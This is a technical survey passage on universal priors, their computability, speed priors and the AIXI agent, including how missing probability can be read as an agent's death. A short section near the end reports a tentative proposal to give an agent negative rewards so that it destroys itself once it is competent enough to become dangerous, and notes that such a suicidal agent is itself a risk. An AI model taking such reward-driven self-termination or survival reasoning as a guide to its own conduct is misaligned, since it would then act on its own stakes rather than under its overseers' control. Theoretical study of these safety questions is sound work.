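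The two methods disagree because they condition on different events. Normalisation gives 2/3, the probability that the first bit is 0 given that there is a first bit. Using the infinite outputs alone gives 1/2, the probability that the first bit is 0 given that the output never ends. B counts in favour of 0 only in the first case. The difference can be much larger. If B had a weight of 0.98, A and C had 0.01 each, and D did not exist, normalisation would give 0 a probability of 0.99, while the infinite outputs alone would still give 1/2.

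With a universal machine, this disagreement fades as data come in. For any computable measure μ, there is a positive constant c such that M(xy) ≥ c · μ(xy) for all x and y. Summing M(xy) over all n-bit strings y gives at least c · μ(x) for every n, so the limit M_∞(x) is also at least c · μ(x). M_∞ therefore dominates every computable measure, even though it excludes the programs that stop. If a computable measure generates the data, the predictions of both methods converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

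For some purposes, leaving the probability missing does real damage. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that chooses actions whose results have the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are, in order to learn about its environment. It considers two environments equally likely. Action α yields a percept with probability 0.1, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β yields the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both. Otherwise the environment ends. Each percept under α has a probability of 0.05, and the formula for entropy gives

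2 · 0.05 · log(1/0.05) ≈ 0.432 for α and 0.5 · log(1/0.5) = 0.5 for β.

The agent chooses β, although it can learn nothing from the percept. After normalisation, α has an entropy of 1 bit and β has 0, so the agent chooses α instead.

### Completing the probabilities with a reflective oracle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) assigns the missing probability with a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that toss coins and may consult the device themselves. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, prints 1 with a probability greater than a given fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if the program prints 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p. In any other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

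A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids a contradiction by returning a random answer, which is yes half of the time. The program then prints each bit with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules permit any answer in that case.

Leike and colleagues find the completed probability of a 1 by searching for the value of p at which the oracle's answers change from yes to no, taking the average if the answers are random. Suppose a program prints a first bit with the probabilities in the example, 1/2 for 0 and 1/4 for 1. The oracle must answer yes for p below 1/4 and no for p above 1/2, and may give either answer in between. The completed probability of 0 can therefore be anything from 1/2 to 3/4, a range that includes the results of both other methods. After a 0, those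 methods give another 0 probability 1, but a reflective oracle may give a 1 a probability of up to 1/2, because the weight of B is still unassigned.

The choice is arbitrary but consistent, so if one program runs another, the oracle completes both in the same way. The mixture of all completed programs is therefore itself a completed program, and it is a measure that dominates all the others. No mixture of all computable measures is computable. But the class of completed programs includes every computable measure, so one class can contain both ordinary probabilities and a universal prior if its members may use the oracle.

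Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is limit computable. At stage k, their algorithm considers only the first k questions, restricts the answers' probabilities to multiples of 2^-k, and runs each program for at most k steps. It can check in finite time whether a table of answers breaks the rules. If every extension of the current table breaks them, the algorithm goes back and revises earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm can return to each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge.

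It follows that no program can decide halting with the help of every reflective oracle. If one could, it could use the limit computable oracle to work out what that oracle would answer about a given program, without asking it directly. We could then write a program that works out the oracle's answer about its own output and prints the opposite. This program would use no randomness in choosing its output, so the oracle would have to be right about it, which is a contradiction.

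This construction was meant to let agents consider hypotheses about other agents as powerful as themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, and its own variant of them, for a similar problem in which an agent's hypotheses must cover its own policy. For a single agent that only needs its probabilities to sum to one, normalisation is simpler and requires no arbitrary choice of oracle.

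### How hard each version is to approximate

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter determine how close an algorithm can come to each version of the prior. The table below states their results in words. A halting oracle is a device that answers every halting question, and "semicomputable" covers approximation from below and from above.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation, given a string |
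|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable, not computable | Limit computable, not semicomputable |
| M_norm | Limit computable, not semicomputable | Limit computable, not semicomputable |
| M_∞ | Not limit computable, but a halting oracle allows approximation from above | Limit computable only with a halting oracle |
| M_∞, normalised | Limit computable only with a halting oracle | Limit computable only with a halting oracle |

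M_norm can't be lower semicomputable. Its probabilities sum to one, so if it were lower semicomputable it would also be computable, and by Putnam's diagonal argument no computable prior dominates every computable measure. The same reasoning applies to any other way of filling in all the missing probability, so a universal prior of this kind can't both be lower semicomputable and have probabilities that sum to one.

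Predictions use the ratio M(xy)/M(x), the probability that y follows x. The estimates of M(xy) and M(x) both increase as more programs print their output, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall.

To compute M_∞, an algorithm has to determine which programs will go on printing forever. With a halting oracle, it can calculate the total probability that M gives to all extensions of x by n bits. This total falls as n increases, because fewer programs print that many bits, and M_∞(x) is its limit. But even with the oracle, the algorithm can't determine at any stage how much further the total will fall.

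To prove that M_∞ is not limit computable for some universal machines, Leike and Hutter build a machine T′ whose M_∞ contains the answers to a harder problem. We can use the problem of deciding which programs on the original list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … are total. For each n, let p_n be a program that prints n ones and a zero, then runs program n on the inputs 0, 1, 2, … in turn, printing another 0 each time a run halts. Its output is infinite exactly when φ_n is total. T′ works as follows:

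- If its input begins with n ones and a zero, for n ≥ 1, it runs p_n.
- If its input begins with 00, it imitates T on the rest.
- If its input begins with 01, it imitates T on the rest but prints the opposite of each bit.

T′ is universal because it can imitate T. Flipping every bit in the string of n ones and a zero gives n zeros and a one. Inputs that begin with 00 or 01 contribute equally to both strings, because T′ prints each of T's outputs both unchanged and with its bits flipped, with the same weight. The only other program that contributes to either string is p_n, which has weight 2^-(n+1). It contributes to the first string, and its weight remains in M_∞ only if its output is infinite. The first string's value therefore exceeds the second's by 2^-(n+1) if φ_n is total, and the two values are equal if it is not.

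If M_∞ were limit computable, an algorithm could guess that φ_n is total whenever its current estimate of this difference was above 2^-(n+2). The guesses would eventually settle on the right answer, so a halting oracle could decide which functions are total, which is impossible.

The same argument works for the normalised version, because dividing by a constant no greater than one doesn't make the difference smaller. M doesn't have this problem because it includes the weight of p_n as soon as the program has printed n ones and a zero, whatever the program does next. Leike and Hutter leave open whether the result holds for every universal machine, but expect that it does.

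### De Blanc's example prior

The example prior in de Blanc's 2009 paper, which gives weight only to total programs, has the normalising constant

O = Σ 2^-i, over all i for which φ_i is total.

The probability of an environment is the sum of the normalised weights of all programs that compute it. The binary digits of O show which programs are total, just as those of H_k show which programs halt on k. Program 6 in the earlier table halts only for even k, so its digit is 0 in O but 1 in H_k for every even k.

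O is harder to approximate than the normalising constant Z_k. An algorithm can approach Z_k from below, but O is not even limit computable, because its digits determine which functions are total, just as M_∞ does for T′. This prior still satisfies the computable lower bound condition with λ(i) = 2^-i, because O is less than one and so a total program's environment has a probability of at least 2^-i.

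The utility-penalised prior P_k has the opposite properties, since it is limit computable but has no computable lower bound. Having such a bound is therefore separate from how well an algorithm can approximate the prior. De Blanc's theorem depends only on the lower bound, so an agent with his example prior and an unbounded computable utility function still has no finite expected utility for untried actions, however hard the prior's exact probabilities are to compute.

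### Sterkenburg's objection

The argument for leaving some probability unassigned is that it makes M lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg objects that M's predictions, which are the purpose of a predictor, are still not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter proved this first, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof.

Suppose an algorithm could approximate from below M's probability that the next bit is 1 after any given string. We could then build a sequence that M predicts badly. We first search for a number t such that, after t ones, the probability of another 1 is more than 1/2, which approximation from below is enough to confirm. We write down those t ones followed by a 0, then search for another run of ones after which the probability of a 1 is again more than 1/2. The search always succeeds because any finite string followed by endless ones is a computable sequence, and M learns to predict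 every computable sequence.

The sequence we build this way is also computable, so M should learn to predict it. But wherever the sequence has a 0, M assigned a probability of more than 1/2 to a 1. This contradiction shows that the algorithm can't exist.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that normalising M weakens the reply that we can still approximate the prior even though it is uncomputable. This is true for the probabilities of strings, but for predictions M and M_norm are at the same level of computability, so a predictor gains nothing from leaving some probability unassigned.

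Sterkenburg asks why we shouldn't use a plain mixture of all computable measures if we give up on semicomputable predictions. Solomonoff's 1964 paper already included such a mixture and noted that it was not computable. The mixture gives ordinary probabilities, learns every computable measure, and assumes only that the data come from a computable measure. That assumption seems more natural to Sterkenburg than the one behind M, which is that the data come from a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

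Leike and Hutter would reply that an ideal must be at least limit computable. Otherwise, they argue, no ordinary machine can approximate it, and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI itself is not limit computable, partly because it is hard to determine whether two actions are exactly equally good, but they construct a limit computable version that comes within any chosen ε of the best possible value. M and M_norm are also limit computable. M_∞ is not, at least for some universal machines, and neither is de Blanc's example prior.

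A plain mixture can pass if we replace the programs that fail instead of dropping them. A program that computes a measure must return the probability of x to within 2^-j for every string x and every j, and we can put these pairs (x, j) in a fixed order. If program n returns a value for every pair, and at each step some measure fits all the values so far, let μ_n be the measure it computes. Otherwise, there is a first pair at which the program fails, either because it never returns a value or because no measure fits the new value together with the earlier ones. Then let μ_n be a simple measure that fits the earlier values, for example the first one on a fixed list of measures that assign rational probabilities to all strings up to some length and make each later bit a fair coin toss. The list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, … contains every computable measure and nothing else.

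With a halting oracle, an algorithm can calculate μ_n(x) to within 2^-j by checking whether program n fails at any question up to the one about this value. If it does, the algorithm can find the replacement and calculate its value exactly. If it doesn't, the program's answer is accurate enough even if the program fails later, because the replacement has to fit that answer as well. The algorithm can therefore also calculate

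Σ_n 2^-n · μ_n(x)

to any accuracy, since the terms after the Nth add up to at most 2^-N.

An ordinary algorithm can imitate this calculation by assuming that each program runs forever until it sees the program halt. Each calculation depends on the answers to only finitely many halting questions, so these assumptions are eventually all correct. The mixture is therefore limit computable. It also gives every computable measure a positive weight, its probabilities sum to exactly one, and it gives the empty string a probability of one. Because the list includes the fair coin, every string has a positive probability, so the mixture's predictions are also limit computable.

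This mixture only requires an algorithm to check whether a program has failed yet, whereas De Blanc's prior requires it to determine whether the program will ever fail. Leike and Hutter's demand therefore rules out some plain mixtures but is not a reason to prefer M to all of them. M still has the advantages that its probabilities for strings are lower semicomputable and that it belongs to the class of hypotheses it covers.

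Sterkenburg also doubts that limit computability makes a predictor usable in practice. Each prediction has to be made in finite time, so someone has to decide when the current estimate is good enough. If an algorithm makes that decision, the resulting predictions are computable and, by Putnam's argument, no longer universal. If no algorithm can make it, the estimates' eventual convergence is of little use to anyone who has to predict the next bit now.

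## Priors that an algorithm can compute

An agent that has to act on its probabilities may be better off with a prior that an algorithm can calculate to any requested accuracy, even if the prior isn't universal. Some of these priors also keep expected utility finite. But Hilary Putnam's 1963 diagonal argument shows that there are limits to what any of them can learn.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

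Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal method of inductive inference. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method can meet both conditions.

Suppose that an algorithm computes the probability that the next bit is 1 after any string of bits. We can use it to build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we estimate the probability of a 1 to within 1/8, then write 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. (We use an estimate because no algorithm can always tell whether a computable number is exactly 1/2.) Each bit we write had a predicted probability of at most 5/8, so the predictions never converge to the correct bits. The sequence is computable because we need only the original algorithm to build it.

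Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n bits, s of which were ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. We build a sequence by always writing the less probable bit, or 0 if the two are tied. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It is then 1/3, so we write 1. The next probabilities are 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the sequence we write is 010101…. Laplace's rule never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2, even though the bits simply alternate.

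A mixture of Laplace's rule and the hypothesis that the bits alternate would learn this sequence quickly. But this mixture is also computable, so the same construction gives another sequence that the mixture never learns.

The first n bits of the diagonal sequence have probability at most (5/8)^n, so the whole sequence has probability zero. A prior with computable predictions therefore rules out at least one sequence that a program can generate, and no amount of data will correct this. For the same reason, such a prior can't satisfy de Blanc's premise that every total computable function has positive probability, so his theorem doesn't apply. This alone doesn't make expected utility finite.

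### Hypotheses that always halt

The most direct way to get a computable prior is to admit only programs from a list on which every program halts. One such list contains programs for all the primitive recursive functions, which can be computed with basic arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is set in advance. Another contains every program, modified to stop and return 0 if it reaches a time limit, such as 2^(n+k) steps for program n on input k. Let ψ_1, ψ_2, ψ_3, … be the functions computed by the programs on such a list, and let utility again be a whole number of at least 1.

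An algorithm can now calculate the weight

2^-n / u(ψ_n(k))

exactly, by running the nth program until it halts and applying u to the result. As with a list of outcomes, the normalising constant Z_k and the probabilities are then computable too, and expected utility is finite, at 1/Z_k. The formula 2^-n / u failed over all programs only because some of them don't halt.

Dividing by the largest utility over the first n actions also works better here, because every program on the list has an outcome for every action. The agent therefore has a single computable prior that gives each action a finite expected utility.

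The restriction excludes other total functions besides the list's diagonal function. The primitive recursive list, for example, omits the function that maps k to 3↑ᵏ3, where ↑ᵏ means k of Knuth's arrows, because it grows faster than any primitive recursive function. The agent can still consider the hypothesis that a mugger will produce 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, since every constant function is primitive recursive. But it can't consider a machine that produces 3↑ᵏ3 for whatever k the agent enters.

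Restricting the hypotheses doesn't replace the penalty. Let u(y) = y + 1, and give the nth primitive recursive program a weight of 2^-n. For each j, one program on the list returns a tower of j twos whatever the action. Its text consists of a fixed part and the number j, which takes about 2 log j bits, so its place on the list is at most C · j² for some constant C. Its contribution to expected utility is therefore more than

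2^-(C · j²) · (tower of j twos),

which grows without limit. Even if C is 2^101, the term for j = 6 is already enormous, because a tower of six twos is 2^(2^65,536).

With a restricted list of hypotheses and ordinary weights, expected utility can be finite even when utility is unbounded, but only if utility grows very slowly compared with the outcomes that the hypotheses can produce. Let M(n) be the largest outcome that any of the first n programs returns for any of the first n actions, and let u(y) be one plus the number of values m for which M(m) is less than y. Then u is computable and unbounded. For n ≥ k, the outcome ψ_n(k) is at most M(n), so its utility is at most n. Expected utility is therefore finite under the weights 2^-n, because the sum of 2^-n · n converges. De Blanc's theorem rules this out when the hypotheses include every total computable function that fits the data.

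### Dividing by running time

A second approach keeps all the programs on the original list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and penalises slow ones. Let t_n(k) be the number of steps that program n takes to halt on k, and define

r_k(n) = 2^-n / t_n(k) if program n halts on k, and r_k(n) = 0 if it does not.

An algorithm can compute these weights without deciding which programs halt. To find r_k(n) to within ε, it runs program n for t steps, where t is greater than 2^-n / ε. If the program halts within t steps, the algorithm calculates the weight exactly. Otherwise, the weight is at most 2^-n / t, which is less than ε, so the algorithm can output 0. For the tenth program and an accuracy of one in a million, 977 steps are enough.

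With the utility penalty, waiting for a program to halt gives no such upper bound. A program that has run for a trillion steps may still halt and return an outcome with a utility of 1, which would give it the full weight of 2^-n. Suppose we change program 5 so that it returns 0 when it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose an outcome of 0 has a utility of 1. The program's utility-penalised weight is then 1/32 if the conjecture is false and 0 if it is true. The conjecture has already been checked for about 2 × 10^18 even numbers, all of which the program must test before it can halt, so its running-time weight is less than 1.6 × 10^-20 whether or not the conjecture is true.

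The sum of the weights r_k(n) is also computable, because no weight exceeds 2^-n. Dividing each weight by this sum gives computable probabilities that sum to exactly one, and every program that halts on k has a positive probability. This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, which concerns predictions of an unending sequence, because the prior only has to cover the outcome of a single action.

Expected utility is finite if utility never exceeds running time, because each program then contributes at most 2^-n before normalisation. But a program can print a number with a million binary digits in a few million steps. If utility is the number itself, it can be close to 2^1,000,000, and dividing by a running time of a few million barely reduces it.

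### A penalty derived from the utility function

To keep expected utility finite, the penalty has to grow as fast as the utility that a program could have produced in the time it took. Suppose that outcomes are strings of bits. A machine can print at most t bits in t steps, so we define

F(t) = 1 + the largest |u(x)| of any outcome x with at most t bits.

There are finitely many such outcomes, so an algorithm can calculate F(t) by checking all of them. The new weights are

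q_k(n) = 2^-n / F(t_n(k)) if program n halts on k, and q_k(n) = 0 if it does not.

F never decreases, and it grows without limit because u is unbounded. An algorithm can therefore run program n until the program halts or 2^-n / F(t) falls below ε, so the weights are computable. Their sum is computable by the same argument as before.

If program n returns x after t steps, then |u(x)| is less than F(t), so the program contributes less than 2^-n in absolute value to expected utility before normalisation. Expected utility is therefore finite and doesn't depend on the order of the terms, even if some utilities are negative.

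The expected utility may still be impossible to compute if the prior divides an n-bit program's weight of 2^-n by F(t), the maximum utility for running time t. A program that is still running could eventually return an outcome with close to the maximum utility and add almost 2^-n to the sum, so waiting longer doesn't reduce the possible error. If the prior divides by t · F(t) instead, a program still running after t steps can add at most 2^-n / t, and the agent can calculate the expected utility of each action to any accuracy.

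This prior also violates the computable lower bound condition. When u is at least 1, q_k(n) is at most the utility-penalised weight 2^-n / u(φ_n(k)), because F(t) is larger than the utility of anything the program could have printed. A computable function that gave a positive lower bound on q_k(n) for every program that halts on k would therefore do the same for the utility-penalised weights, and no such function exists. The earlier argument about the probabilities of functions also applies to this prior.

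An algorithm may be able to calculate every probability to any accuracy but unable to give a positive lower bound for each positive one, because a good approximation may not show whether a number is positive. If a program is still running after a trillion steps, its weight is between 0 and some tiny number. The weight is positive if the program eventually halts and zero if it doesn't. To give a positive lower bound for every halting program, the algorithm would need a limit on how long each one could run before halting.

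Dividing by F(t) severely penalises programs that run for a long time. If u(y) = y + 1 and outcomes are binary numbers, F(t) is 2^t + 1. Suppose program 4 in the earlier table takes 20 steps to return 16. Dividing by F(t) gives it a weight of about 6 × 10^-8, while dividing by utility gives 1/272. A program that takes 1,000 steps to return 0 has its weight divided by about 10^301, although the outcome has a utility of only 1. Yudkowsky's objection that a running-time penalty favours a painted backdrop over real galaxies is much stronger here, because each additional step halves the probability.

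Running time depends on the action, so these weights also give a different prior for each action. For a single computable prior, we can use the longest time that program n takes on any of the first n actions. Some programs with positive weight will still fail to halt on later actions, and no computable choice of weights can prevent this without also excluding some total programs. An algorithm can list every program with positive weight by calculating the weights more and more accurately. These programs can't be exactly the total programs, because no algorithm can list exactly the total programs.

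Putnam's argument therefore applies to this single prior in a different way. The prior gives every total program a positive weight, and the weights are computable, so its predictions can't be computable. To predict the outcome of a later action, the agent would have to know which of the remaining programs return an outcome.

### A constant chance of failure at each step

In an online discussion of Pascal's mugging, one participant proposed a penalty that doesn't depend on the utility function. At each step, a program has a chance of 1/R of failing completely, so the weight of program n is

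2^-n · (1 − 1/R)^t

if it halts after t steps. The proposal's author suggested basing R on evidence about how long the universe will last.

These weights are computable because the factor (1 − 1/R)^t approaches zero as a program keeps running. If R is a million, an algorithm needs to run each program for at most about 14 million steps to compute its weight to within one part in a million.

The proposal works if a program needs at least one step for each unit of utility, for example because utility is the number of people it simulates. The product t · (1 − 1/R)^t never exceeds about 0.37R, so expected utility before normalisation is at most 0.37R. A mugger who promises to simulate 3↑↑↑3 people needs at least that many steps, and the chance of completing them is negligible.

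If a program only has to print a description of the outcome, expected utility can still diverge. Let utility again be y + 1, where y is a binary number, and suppose that a program takes ten steps to print each digit. With R at a million, each extra digit lowers the chance of finishing by about 0.001% but doubles the utility. A program that prints L ones therefore contributes about

2^-n · 1.99998^L

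before normalisation, if we ignore the time it takes to set up its counter. When L is a tower of j twos, n is at most a constant times j², so these contributions grow without limit.

A much smaller R would stop this example, but any fixed penalty fails for some computable utility function. Let g(t) be a computable, positive and decreasing function by which we multiply the weight of a program that halts after t steps. A program can return the number j by copying it from its own text, which takes at most D · j steps for some constant D. Its place on the list is again at most C · j². If u(j) is at least 2^(j³) / g(j²), then for large j the program contributes at least

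2^-(C · j²) · g(D · j) · 2^(j³) / g(j²) ≥ 2^(j³ − C · j²),

which has no upper limit. F(t) avoids this because we derive it from u. An agent that used it would have to revise its beliefs about the world if its preferences changed.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber published the best-known running-time penalty, the speed prior, in 2002. Like Solomonoff's prior M, it assigns probabilities to bit sequences, but unlike M it is computable. In a 2000 report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he based it on the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

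The speed prior of a string is the probability that the output of the following random procedure begins with that string. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, it sets an allowance of 2^i steps. It then runs a universal machine, tossing a coin for each program bit that the machine reads and halving the allowance each time. Each doubling of the allowance is half as likely as the last, so the expected running time is infinite, like the expected prize in the St. Petersburg game. An agent whose utility was the number of steps in the computation of its world would therefore have infinite expected utility under the speed prior.

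Schmidhuber draws bold conclusions about physics from the speed prior. If the prior is right, neutron decay only looks random, and a short, fast algorithm determines when each neutron decays. Infinite futures have probability zero, and the chance that our universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^-n, provided that later states don't take much less computation than earlier ones. Few people would accept these conclusions just to have a prior that is easier to compute.

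Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, gave the first analysis of how long such priors take to compute and how well they predict. They show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^-2|p| / t(p, x), over all programs p for x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. The program's length counts twice. Their own variant counts it only once:

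S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^-|p| / t(p, x), over all programs p for x.

Under S_Kt, the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t, as Schmidhuber's postulate requires. Both priors are semimeasures.

The table summarises the results. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the string's length.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
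|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate the probability of any string | Exponential, and not polynomial | At most doubly exponential, and not polynomial |
| Time to predict the next bit of a sequence that a polynomial-time program generates | Polynomial | At most exponential in a power of the length |
| Errors in the first n bits of such a sequence | At most a constant times log n | At most a constant times log n |
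| Random data from a measure that can be estimated in polynomial time | No useful bound proved | Extra loss of at most order √(n log n) |

In phase i, both algorithms run every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. After k phases, the unfinished programs can add at most 2^-k to S_Fast, so its possible error halves with each phase. For S_Kt, the bound on the error is 2/(k + 1), which shrinks far more slowly because there are many long programs and this prior penalises their length only once. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 takes 10 phases (18,434 steps) for S_Fast and 1,999 phases (about 10^605 steps) for S_Kt.

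The extra cost of S_Kt buys a guarantee for random data. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities has an expected loss of L, the loss of a predictor based on S_Kt exceeds this by at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where D grows no faster than log n. It is enough that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the true probabilities from below to within a constant factor. The same proof fails for S_Fast because of the doubled length penalty, and Filan and colleagues suspect that the result itself is false for it.

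These priors can learn even though they give every infinite sequence a probability of zero. A program takes at least n steps to print n bits, so S_Kt gives the first n bits of any sequence a probability of at most 1/n. Good prediction only requires this probability to fall slowly. If a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, S_Kt gives them a probability of at least 2^-100 / n². After a million bits, the total logarithmic loss is at most about 140 bits, compared with a million bits for a predictor that gives each bit a probability of 1/2.

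Filan and colleagues prove that neither prior is computable in polynomial time by using Putnam's construction with a time limit. If a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate S_Kt closely, we could generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit with the lower estimated probability. The predictor would be wrong about every bit, but it should make only about log n errors on a sequence that can be generated in polynomial time.

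An agent can avoid this long computation by fixing a time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues compare their prior, S_Kt, with Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which is computable in polynomial time and predicts measures that meet chosen limits on computing time and program length. This method again restricts the list of hypotheses, and it excludes some measures that take only slightly longer to compute. S_Kt covers every polynomial limit at once, but it is far too slow to use.

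### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of universal priors might reply that an agent can use a computable approximation to M, so it doesn't need a different prior. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with their answer to another objection.

The other objection is that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. After a long run of zeros, M may give a high probability to either another zero or a one, depending on the machine. The usual answer is that the choice matters less as the data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so if a computable measure generates the data, their predictions converge with probability one.

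According to Sterkenburg, defenders can't answer the first objection with convergence and also answer the second with computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the two may never agree.

Laplace's rule and the equal mixture of it with the alternating sequence show how this can happen. After 0101010101, Laplace's rule gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the mixture gives it about 0.9998. If the bits continue to alternate, the mixture's probability for each next bit approaches 1 and that of Laplace's rule remains close to 1/2, so more shared evidence doesn't make their predictions agree. Both methods count as approximations to M, because Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method does for a suitable choice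 of universal machine and time limit.

Neth considers the reply that the agent's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting them. This would avoid the problem if an agent could have an uncomputable prior, but Neth doubts this because any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. The reply is more plausible if the uncomputable prior is an ideal standard for judging agents, but then it doesn't determine which approximation an agent should use.

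We could also accept only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. These would converge, but they would all exclude the same computable sequences. Sterkenburg similarly concludes that every computable learning method has restrictive assumptions, and that examining these assumptions is more useful than aiming for universality.

Suppose we define the speed prior S_Kt on two universal machines that can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown. If a polynomial-time program generates the data, each prior has a total logarithmic loss of at most a constant times log n over the first n bits. The average difference between their predictions therefore tends to zero. There is no such guarantee for sequences that take longer than polynomial time to compute.

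## Expected utility when a hypothesis stops predicting

Universal priors and speed priors can include programs that stop printing, but these programs still cause a problem when the agent calculates expected utility. Suppose a hypothesis program returns five percepts and then runs forever without returning a sixth. If utility depends on the whole history, it is undefined for a history that ends after five percepts, just as u(φ_n(k)) is undefined when program n never halts on k. The agent therefore needs a rule for assigning utility to such histories. Most work on this question concerns AIXI, an idealised agent.

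### AIXI and its two value functions

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. In each cycle t, it chooses one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many percepts, each an observation and a reward r_t. Its hypotheses are the lower semicomputable semimeasures that assign probabilities to percepts given the actions so far. AIXI combines them in a mixture ξ that weights each hypothesis ν by 2^-K(ν), so ξ is a version of M for an agent that can influence its data. A discount factor γ_t makes later rewards count for less and keeps their sum finite. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under ξ.

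No algorithm can compute such a policy, whichever universal machine we use. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If the policy were computable, we could also compute an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the policy and a reward of 1 in every cycle after it first deviates. An agent that follows the policy there receives only zeros, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0. But ξ gives this environment some positive weight w, so the expected value of deviating never falls below w. Deviating therefore eventually has the higher expected value, which means the policy was not optimal.

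Hutter's original definition of a policy's value adds up the rewards of all histories with m percepts, weighted by their probabilities, and then lets m grow without limit. If a history ends, even the rewards received before the end drop out of the sum. Leike and Hutter give an example in which action α yields a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β yields a tiny reward ε, followed by zeros forever. Under the original definition, α has value 0, so the agent chooses β.

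The alternative, which they call the recursive value function, counts every reward with the probability of receiving it:

V = Σ_t γ_t · Σ_h r_t(h) · ν(h),

where h ranges over the histories with t percepts and r_t(h) is the last reward in h. The agent now chooses α. The two definitions differ in the same way as M_∞ and M, because the original one considers only histories that never end. It also has the same drawback as M_∞. With some universal machines, no limit computable policy comes within a small enough ε of the best value by the original definition, while the recursive definition always allows one.

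### Missing probability as death

When a hypothesis ν gives the possible next percepts a total probability of less than 1, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. If the total is 0.9, for example, the agent dies in that cycle with probability 0.1. This fits the formal model, in which a policy chooses an action only after a percept, so an agent that receives no more percepts takes no more actions.

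This is provably equivalent to an environment in which no probability is missing. The new environment has an extra percept, "dead", with a reward of 0. Its probability is whatever ν leaves unassigned, and once it appears it repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the added percepts contribute no reward. An agent that uses the recursive value function therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody chose that reward.

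Death counts as a reward of 0, so it is the worst outcome if all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment and has only negative rewards will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. With non-negative rewards, it avoids such actions if some other action has a positive value.

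Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the death reading with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always yields a reward of 1. Action 2 yields a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction first. The discount factor is 2^-t. Always choosing action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its tth reward with probability 2^-t, so this policy is worth

Σ_t 2^-t · 2 · 2^-t = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

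The agent chooses the safe policy only because of where the zero of the reward scale lies. Adding a constant c to both rewards adds c to the value of the safe policy but only c/3 to that of the risky one, because an agent following the risky policy often doesn't survive to collect the reward. The values become 1 + c and (2 + c)/3, so the risky policy is better whenever c is below −1/2. If c is −0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, both still positive, but the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47. In an environment that never ends, the same change would lower both values equally. As with the 1/u rule, the agent's behaviour depends on a zero point that its preferences between complete histories don't determine.

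Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this dependence as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could become dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk. A less drastic response is to include the "dead" percept in the model and choose its reward deliberately.

Under the death reading, surviving also makes the agent believe that its environment is safer. If each cycle carries a 1/2 chance of death, surviving ten cycles is 1,024 times less probable than in a normalised version of the same environment, where nothing is fatal. An agent that survives them therefore multiplies its odds on the safe version by 1,024. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI goes on surviving, its estimated chance of dying in the next cycle tends to zero, whatever the true risk. The update follows Bayes'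 rule, but only the agent's death could count against the safe version, and the agent never observes its own death.

This applies only to the actions the agent takes. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps learns nothing about jumping. It can become certain that it will live forever and still be convinced that jumping would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

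In a paper first presented in 2025, Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting a program that stops making predictions as providing no information about what comes next, rather than as predicting that nothing does. The semimeasure then represents all the probability measures that could complete it.

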